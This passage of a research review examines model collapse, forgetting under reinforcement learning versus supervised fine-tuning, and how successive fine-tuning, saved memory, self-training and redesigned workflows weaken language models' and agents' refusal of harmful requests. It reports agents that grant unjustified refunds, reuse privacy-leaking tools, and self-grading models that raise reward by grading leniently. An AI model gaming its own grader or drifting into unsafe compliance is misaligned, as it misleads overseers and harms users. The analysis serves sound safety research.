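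After 50 generations, the score had fallen by 151 in the chain that restarted and by 1,537 in the chain that kept its weights. Divided over 384 directions, these drops mean that the spread in a typical direction shrank by about a third in the restarted chain and by 98% in the other. Feedback through the data alone therefore reduced variety slowly, and carrying the weights forward made the loss far greater.

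The two chains ranked the other way round on a second score, a cautious upper limit on variety, which fell by 142 for the restarted chain and only 2 for the other. Gu and colleagues explain that this limit is too loose to detect the early stages of collapse. A simple measure of repeated phrases agreed with the main score. Even so, the size of the gap between the chains depends heavily on the measure used.

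The gap also has more than one possible cause. By the end, the model that kept its weights had trained for 250 epochs, compared with 5 for each restarted model. Its output may have narrowed because its own text fed back into it, because it had trained for so long on a small amount of similar material, or both. Liu's control makes the second explanation less likely to account for all of the narrowing, but that control used fresh text in every generation and measured grammar instead of variety of meaning.

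Gu and colleagues consider the chain that keeps its weights the realistic one, but in 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model that had started from its predecessor's weights. Both can be right about different practices. Repeatedly fine-tuning one model on its own text resembles the chain that keeps its weights, while pretraining each new model from scratch is closer to the chain that restarts, though not identical to it.

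### Several models that learn from each other

Real training data contain the output of many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a Wikipedia dataset of fixed size among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all the text the copies had generated, then divided it equally among the copies again. They ran the experiment for ten rounds with OPT-125M and with GPT-2.

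A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the real data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds for both kinds of model, and the best group size grew as Hodel and West included more rounds in the average. With a model of 350 million weights, the single model and the pair deteriorated more than with the smaller one, which increased the advantage of larger groups. The advantage persisted when the researchers replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in each round or varied the temperature.

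Hodel and West attribute this to diversity, since models that differ can correct one another's errors. But dividing the data also means that each model trains less. Over all ten rounds, each of the 16 models processes fewer tokens than the single model does in its first round. The models keep their weights between rounds, so less training also changes them less. Training a single model on one sixteenth of the data could separate the two explanations. The experiment shows that ten rounds of generated data need not raise perplexity, but it is weaker evidence that diversity is the reason.

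Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give a theory of such networks. They draw an arrow from one model to another whenever the second trains on the first one's output. They call a source stable if it never changes. Examples are a supply of real data and a model that its developer no longer updates. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have after training on the same amount of real data grows without limit.

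For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical estimates, they prove that which models collapse depends only on the arrows. A model collapses if it receives nothing from a stable source, either directly or through other models. Every model that learns from a collapsing model, directly or indirectly, also collapses.

Suppose three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on 90% real data and 10% output from one of the three. The fourth collapses too. Its estimate is roughly a weighted average of its sources, so its squared error grows about 1% as fast as that of its unstable source, but without limit. A model trained entirely on text from a frozen model doesn't collapse in this sense, though it may inherit the frozen model's mistakes.

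In another example, four models train on the output of a frozen fifth model, and one of the four also receives real data. None of them collapses. If the frozen model's developer starts training it on the output of one of the four, all five collapse.

This theory explains why the share of generated data is a poor guide to risk. In the most common situation, every developer includes a constant share of real data, so no model is cut off from a stable source and the theorem predicts no collapse, however many rounds follow. This guarantee assumes that the models generate fair samples and that the amount of data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It also covers only overall error, so a model could meet the condition and still lose rare cases.

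## Experiments that update a model's weights in sequence

To measure forgetting, researchers test a model's old abilities, train it on a new task and test the old abilities again. In sequential experiments, they repeat the training and retesting for several tasks. Each test question starts a new context, as in the collapse experiments, so any decline in the old abilities comes from changes to the weights.

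A model can also lose earlier abilities when it is trained on text written by people. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several datasets in turn, including school mathematics problems and then medical exam questions, both written by people. Training on the medical questions lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics by 32.5 percentage points. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which models with only 6 million weights learned from English text and then from Spanish text. They lost some of their English, and more when the learning rate (the size of each update step) was high.

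### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulation and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

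Their reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, and the researchers kept only correct ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed the old scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of the old abilities, most of all in mathematics. In chemistry, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all showed the same trade-off.

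The two methods differ in two respects. In reinforcement learning the answers come from the model itself, and the model can also learn from wrong answers, because the update makes them less likely. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Objective | Who writes the answers | Does it use wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
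| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Little |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model, in advance | No | Much more |
| SimPO | Other models, in advance | Yes | Much more |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and, in effect, applies supervised fine-tuning to the correct ones. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, so the advantage came from using the current model's own answers (on-policy data) rather than from learning from wrong answers.

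### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. Their best candidate was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

E[KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

A developer can calculate this without any data from the old tasks. Because reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of computing power, the researchers did most of the search with a small image network. Given a handwritten digit, the network had to answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a picture of a 4. It first learned this task together with recognizing clothes. It then trained on digits alone, and the researchers measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes.

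On the toy task, with about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve. The best measure of weight change had an R² of only 0.58. For the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates.

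They also tested the idea by constructing labels that were always correct and kept the divergence as small as possible, then using them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. A fixed dataset can therefore protect old abilities if its answers are close enough to what the model would have produced.

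Two correct datasets can require different amounts of change from a network. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives label 4 a probability of 0.4, label 0 a probability of 0.2, the other even labels 0.2 in total and the odd labels 0.2 in total. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd labels and divides the rest by 0.8, which gives 0.5 for label 4, 0.25 for label 0 and 0.25 for the other even labels. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If a dataset labels every even digit 0, as one of the supervised datasets did, the network has to move all its probability to that label, and the divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

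Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning tends towards the closer solution. If one samples answers from a model p and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow the distribution

q(y) = p(y) / p(correct) for every correct answer y

This distribution has the smallest KL(q ‖ p) of all distributions that are always correct. Each update moves the model towards the current q, and under idealised conditions the process ends at the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally satisfy these conditions. The proof also uses KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the predictor of forgetting is KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the toy task, though, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

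The proof doesn't show why a large change on the new task damages old abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave this question open. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a partial answer at the level of single tokens. Supervised data contain many tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability while assigning a high probability to a different token, but the model's own answers rarely contain such tokens. When the researchers excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks.

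### The evidence from *Retaining by Doing*

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison with four Llama and Qwen models. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, they tested each model on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The supervised answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, again with the wrong ones removed. For the larger models the results in percentage points were:

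| Model | New task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
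| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which mattered. Removing the penalty on divergence from the original model changed the results little, except for instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with the average of its group, usually learned less but also forgot little. The researchers conclude that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

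They found weaker support for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. Squaring this gives 0.27, well below the 0.96 and 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although those figures come from curves and this one from a straight line. In some pairs of runs, the one with higher divergence forgot less. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on general knowledge with its own initial answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points. With answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the divergence was 9.2 but it lost only 11.9 points.

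The correlation may be low partly because they pooled tasks whose KL divergence ranged from 0.4 to more than 1,200, which makes a single straight line a crude test. In the two smaller models, for which they list the values, GRPO always had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. So KL divergence seems to separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning better than it ranks individual supervised runs.

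Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data with a simple picture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A supervised objective stretches the model's distribution to cover the new data and takes probability away from the old curve. An on-policy objective can shift the new-task curve and leave the old one almost unchanged, but only if the model has a separate curve to shift. With a single curve, the on-policy objective caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one. It also caused forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.

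### Lower learning rates and longer task sequences

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. Developers usually choose the training settings that give the best score on the new task, which can be unnecessarily aggressive. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a supervised run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the top-scoring run but retained 9.27 points more on old tasks. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

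They then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method that uses example answers instead of a reward. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can also see the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of new and old scores. Supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The methods were also close on tool use. On American bar exam questions, however, self-distillation gained more (26.7 points against 23.3) and lost less (5.4 against 9.9). It was also less sensitive to the choice of settings.

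This result weakens the claim that supervised fine-tuning must cause forgetting, but on-policy data still helped in one of three tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the learning rate and still found a clear gap. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a lower rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after more training. Careful settings may therefore remove most of the gap in some cases and only part of it in others.

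Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting, especially over several tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images and text, on five tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when they tested each task immediately after training on it to 48.5% when they tested all five at the end. With supervised fine-tuning it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. Luo and colleagues chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen, and suspect that older benchmarks made forgetting look milder than it is.

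They also explain why KL divergence on the new task can be a poor predictor. If B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D the average divergence per token on the old task, the expected reward on that task changes by at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

For B = 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and D = 0.0001, the limit is 0.1. The formula uses the divergence on the old task. A model can stay close to its predecessor on new inputs while changing a lot on old ones, so Luo and colleagues consider the divergence on the new task a useful substitute only when the two tasks are similar.

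*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. This result also depended on using a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed either one.

### Why training on a model's own output can protect it

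In experiments on model collapse, training on a model's own output is what causes the damage, whereas here it protects old abilities. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a model trains on fresh samples of its own output without any selection. The average direction of the update is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. On average, the model's own samples don't push it anywhere. A finite batch still gives a small push in a random direction, and if each generation fits its batch closely, these pushes add up like the random walk of the refitted Gaussian.

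Reinforcement learning multiplies each term by a score A(y), so the average update is Σ π(y) A(y) ∇ log π(y). This is generally nonzero and points towards answers with higher scores. The new information comes from the grader, while the model's own samples keep the update close to what the model already does.

Chen and colleagues had models answer the training questions once, before training, and then fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. The models still forgot severely, so correct answers alone do not prevent forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible explanation using a simplified classifier. Correct examples also teach the classifier a style, and fitting that style can shift its boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

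In their next test, Chen and colleagues again used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, but had the model write new ones at the start of each epoch. Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights were at least as accurate on the new task as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with mild forgetting or none. This is the most direct evidence that sampling from the current model matters, since the correctness check was the same in both tests. It doesn't show that fresh samples are necessary, because Shenfeld and colleagues got even better results with specially constructed fixed labels.

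A model trained on fresh samples can still get worse if it grades itself. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's own answers. Accuracy improves at first and later falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem, while the reward approaches its maximum. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that graded itself lost about 19 points on an instruction-following test within 400 training steps. Such a model can raise its reward by grading more leniently, without improving its answers.

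The outside information can come from a reward or, in self-distillation, from the example answers. An outside grader can be wrong, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that training on verified answers draws a model towards the grader's mistakes in the long run.

The number of rounds of self-generated data is a less likely explanation. In Chen and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the model wrote new answers for every update. Two passes through 10,000 puzzles in batches of 64 require about 300 updates, so the experiment had far more rounds than most collapse experiments. However, each round changed the weights only a little, whereas in a collapse experiment the model trains on a whole dataset before generating the next. None of these studies varied only the number of rounds, so its effect remains untested.

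Forgetting studies mostly report accuracy, while many definitions of model collapse concern variety or rare cases. If several answers are equally correct, a grader that only checks correctness gives them all the same reward. Random sampling can then make some of them more common and others rarer, as in model collapse. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* didn't test for this, so their results don't rule out the possibility that a model keeps its old skills but gives less varied answers.

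### Lost knowledge and spurious forgetting

When weight updates make a model worse at an old kind of question, it may still have the knowledge but no longer use it to answer. Zheng and colleagues coined the term "spurious forgetting" for this in 2025. Hou and colleagues report that freezing the network's lower layers during training largely prevented it.

Recovery training can distinguish knowledge that a model has lost from knowledge it retains but fails to use. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, describes how Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained models on the old task, often with 50 to 100 examples and one to three epochs. If this restores an ability that originally took thousands of examples to learn, most of the knowledge must have survived, but if recovery requires the full dataset, the knowledge was probably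 lost. A useful control is to train a model that never had the ability on the same examples, since some tasks can be learned from scratch with that few.

Wang suggests that the opening of an answer is the part most vulnerable to forgetting. In standard training, a model adapts strongly to a task only in the first three to five tokens of its answer. Training on another task can change these tokens, and the rest of the answer then follows the wrong start. Wang counts forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations of the old task have changed little but its first token no longer fits the task. This method identified the type of forgetting correctly in 86% to 91% of cases.

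Some results from the comparisons of training methods look like spurious forgetting. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in ordinary conversation, judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 41.6% of cases. The figure was 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning. It seems more likely that the fine-tuned model began to treat every request like a number puzzle than that it lost its knowledge of English, though Chen and colleagues didn't try recovery training. Joshi and colleagues found that scores fell mostly on tests where the model has to write an answer, and changed much less on multiple-choice tests.

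Some evidence suggests deeper changes too. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent paragraphs from Wikipedia before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the relations between paragraphs stayed the same. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. A changed representation might still contain the same knowledge, so these scores don't prove that the model lost any.

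### Safety behaviour under successive fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material can weaken this behaviour. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they measured the attack success rate, the share of a standard set of harmful requests that the model carried out. The rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. Its average over the four stages was 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for Llama.

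To find out which examples did the damage, they calculated the gradient of the loss for each example. The size of this gradient shows how strongly the example pushes on the weights. They then compared training on all the data with training on a random fifth and on the fifth whose gradients were closest to the median:

| Model | Attack success, all data | Attack success, random fifth | Attack success, medium gradients |
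|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random fifth is the fairer comparison, because less training by itself does less damage. The choice of examples still made a large difference. In a separate test on 3,000 general instructions, training on the examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for random examples and 5.8% for examples with medium-sized gradients. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the models learned slightly less from them. Limiting the size of the gradients during training helped little, so a few overly large updates don't fully explain the problem.

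Many of the examples with large gradients had harmless but very short answers, such as a category or a single fact, where the original model would have written a longer reply. This difference from the model's usual output fits the results on KL divergence and on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions.

A developer who relied on multiple-choice reasoning tests could easily miss the loss of safety. On four such tests, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on all the data and the one trained on medium gradients scored within 2 points of each other, although one carried out more than three times as many harmful requests as the other.

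Bach and colleagues connect the damage to a claim by Ji and colleagues (2024) that language models are "elastic". On this view, further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than the later safety training. Most pretraining text isn't chosen to teach refusal, so a return to pretrained behaviour would weaken safety.

To test this, Bach and colleagues measured how far each fine-tuned model was from the version before safety training and from the version after it:

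| Model and training examples | KL divergence from pretrained version | KL divergence from safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, training on examples with large gradients moved behaviour closer to the pretrained version and further from the safety-trained one. But Llama-3.1-8B still behaved much more like its safety-trained version than its pretrained one. Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction in weight space that leads back to the pretrained model. In parts of the last layer, large gradients pointed that way somewhat more than medium ones, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers showed no such effect.

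These measurements are consistent with a pull towards pretrained behaviour but don't establish one. Short answers may resemble a pretrained model's output, in which case training on them would reduce the distance even if the model had no general tendency to revert. Fine-tuning on harmless examples that are equally far from both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

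## Studies of agents in which more than one process is at work

A working agent can change in several ways in the same month. It reads notes from its earlier sessions, its developer trains it on records of its work, and it acquires new tools. If it then becomes less safe or less accurate, its score alone isn't enough to identify which change was responsible. In the most informative studies, researchers alter one part of the agent at a time.

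### External memory

External memory is text that an agent saves in one session and reads back into its context in a later one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual design. After each task, the system condenses the record of what the agent did into a short note and adds it to the memory M. For a new task x, it retrieves the relevant notes M(x) and puts them in the context together with the task:

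y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The weights θ stay the same. The agent's notes affect the output only through the context, as in self-conditioning, but they remain after the session ends. If the coding agent mistakenly saves a note that timeouts are in seconds, clearing the session doesn't remove the error, and every later session that retrieves the note starts with it. Deleting the note prevents this but doesn't repair files the agent has already written. Several agents can also share one memory, so a bad note can affect agents with different weights.

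### The four pathways of "misevolution"

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended, harmful results. They studied changes to an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow (the program that decides when to call the model and how to combine its answers).

To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 software problems in three rounds and write down strategies it had learned. They then sent the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these strategies in the context. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were fixed, so the added text must have caused the change, but it is less clear which part of the text was responsible.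 The prompt with memory also encouraged the model to use lessons from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one, and the researchers didn't test that instruction without the strategies.

A separate experiment used 40 cases about agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three successful and three failed past interactions, then a new request. The histories favoured a bad shortcut, such as granting refunds to everyone. In one medical case, a user had been shot and the agent suggested deep breathing. Seven models behaved unsafely in about 72% of cases on average, and none did so without memory of the past interactions.

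The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The automated judge had to decide whether memory had led the agent to make an inappropriate decision, so a "yes" was unlikely for an agent without memory. In the customer-service cases, the prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that gave refunds too readily was partly following its instructions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report that Shao co-authored, repeated the 40 cases with 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking behaved safely in all of them, with or without memory. The other ten models had the following rates of unsafe behaviour:

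| Field | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

In the sales cases, these models were often unsafe before they had any memory. The customer-service cases give the clearest evidence of an effect, although there were only ten cases per field. Researchers wrote the histories, so these tests measure how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would produce one itself.

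To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents programming tasks and solves them while a Python interpreter checks the solutions. Every model scored lower on safety after training. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually, although the training tasks contained no explicitly harmful material.

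This decline is continual-learning drift. The training data were generated, which may have made the decline worse, but one can't tell without a second run on tasks written by people. One of the two models was a base model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so its decline is poor evidence about how robust such training is. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before this training, it had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but in the examples that Shao and colleagues describe, it did neither afterwards.

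### A sudden change and a gradual one

Shao and colleagues also studied a memory-based customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, that dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and saved the ratings it received. Its behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable until round 60 and then abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. The researchers contrast this sudden change with the gradual decline seen in self-training.

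Such a difference is plausible because a single note can change an answer as soon as the agent retrieves it, while one training step changes the weights only slightly. But the two experiments used models of very different sizes, and one measured refund decisions while the other measured responses to harmful requests. With only ten test queries, each changed answer moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so a modest change can look abrupt. The researchers also smoothed the self-training curves, which can hide a sudden drop. A fairer comparison would run one model on the same tasks twice, save the results to memory in one run and train on them in the other, and use the same safety test for both.

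### Unsafe tools and workflows

Some of the harm in the misevolution study had a cause other than the three processes. Shao and colleagues used a search method to redesign an agent's workflow and make it better at programming. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model's weights had not changed and it had no memory of earlier tasks. The new workflow used the model to generate three separate solutions and then selected one, which was sometimes more detailed and more harmful than the others.

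More attempts could explain most of this. If the model refused each attempt independently with probability 0.363, and the workflow used any attempt that wasn't a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%. The attempts aren't truly independent, since a model refuses some requests much more consistently than others, but the calculation shows that refusals could fall sharply without any change in the model.

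Tools that an agent writes outlast a session, as notes do, but they are executable code. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent could write a tool for a harmless task and reuse it in a more sensitive one. Eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Clearing the context or restoring old weights would not repair such a tool.

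### Experience from harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested whether memory built only from harmless tasks can make agents less safe. They used seven models with fixed weights, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Qwen3 models. The agents built up experience by using websites or planning household chores in a simulation, and then faced harmful requests in similar settings. In the household setting, the researchers used 269 harmless tasks to build experience and 269 hazardous ones to test its effect. The agent retrieved three notes at each step.

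In one version of the experiment, the researchers prepared the memory in advance and froze it. The success rate of harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for web browsers, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases on the largest test were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

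In the other version, the memory kept growing as the agent worked. Unsafe behaviour rose soon after the agents began to save experience and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. The rates may have levelled off because the agent retrieved only a few notes at a time, so once the memory held enough relevant notes, adding more didn't put more of them in the context. When the researchers increased the number of retrieved notes, behaviour became less safe. Recovery was also unlikely in this design because every new note came from a harmless task, so none contained an example of refusing a harmful request.

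In the longest run, which used Qwen3-32B and had more than 800 steps, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 52% to over 55%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a continuing decline in safety. With 657 test cases, however, each rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the run suggests that safety did not recover but is only weak evidence that it kept declining.

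To rule out the effect of length, they removed the notes and expanded the system instructions by the same number of tokens. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests:

| Model | Browser: no memory | Browser: memory | Browser: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
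| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. The control isn't perfectly neutral, because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that could make an agent more careful. Notes about an unrelated subject would have been another useful comparison.

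The researchers attribute this to the content of the notes, which describe how to carry out tasks and include no examples of declining one. This resembles self-conditioning, with carrying out requests as the repeated behaviour. When they added notes from harmful tasks that the agent had refused, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Evidently, the content of the notes can shift the agent towards either carrying out requests or declining them.

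Part of the increase comes from better skills rather than a greater willingness to cause harm. Three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some cases, the agent had previously failed because its output was in the wrong format, and the notes taught it the right one. This was the main cause in 0–17% of the browser cases and 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model. A lower rate of harm before memory can therefore mean that an agent was less competent, so safety tests should record refusals and failed attempts separately.

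### Methods that move a context into the model

The implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived vanishes when the context does, but other methods make the effect of a context last. One of them is on-policy self-distillation, which Joshi and colleagues compared with supervised fine-tuning. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads a question x and some extra text c, known as privileged context, while the student reads only x. Training reduces the following divergence at each token of the student's answer y:

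KL(π_θ₀(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here θ₀ are the teacher's weights, θ the student's, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. The divergence is zero when the student without c gives the same probabilities as the teacher with c. Training therefore puts the text's effect on the model's predictions into the weights, and not necessarily the text itself. Suppose a misleading note raises the probability of a wrong unit from 0.1 to 0.6. Training on that note would push the student's probability towards 0.6 even in sessions without the note, and deleting the note afterwards would not reverse the change.

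Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, varied the type and source of the extra text. The text was a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question. It came from a larger model, from the original model with a check on correctness, or from the original model without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of the nine combinations on each of three datasets, covering logic puzzles, questions that require several facts, and hard mathematics.

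Drift was measured as the KL divergence from the original model on new questions from the training task. The kind of text affected drift more than its source did. For text from the same source, the divergence per token typically differed by a factor of 7.2 between the most and least disruptive kinds, compared with a factor of 1.4 between sources for text of the same kind. Each combination of kind and source was run once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

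They measured forgetting separately, with five older benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 3.0 percentage points, although instruction following fell by up to 8.3 points. Divergence per token hardly predicted these changes (rank correlation −0.19), and divergence per answer predicted them somewhat better (−0.48). Shenfeld and colleagues found a much stronger link in their experiments. One difficulty is that average answer length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens, so the two measures ranked the trained models very differently. None of the five benchmarks tested refusals or goals.

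Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, stores text in a part of the model that is easy to reset. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains a large table of vectors. At each position in a text, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up 16 rows and adds the result to its internal state. Wu leaves this table, T⁰, unchanged and adds a removable patch Δ, so the model reads T⁰ + Δ. A small separate network, the writer, converts new text into changes to the patch without any gradient steps during use. For each row j that the text touches, the update is

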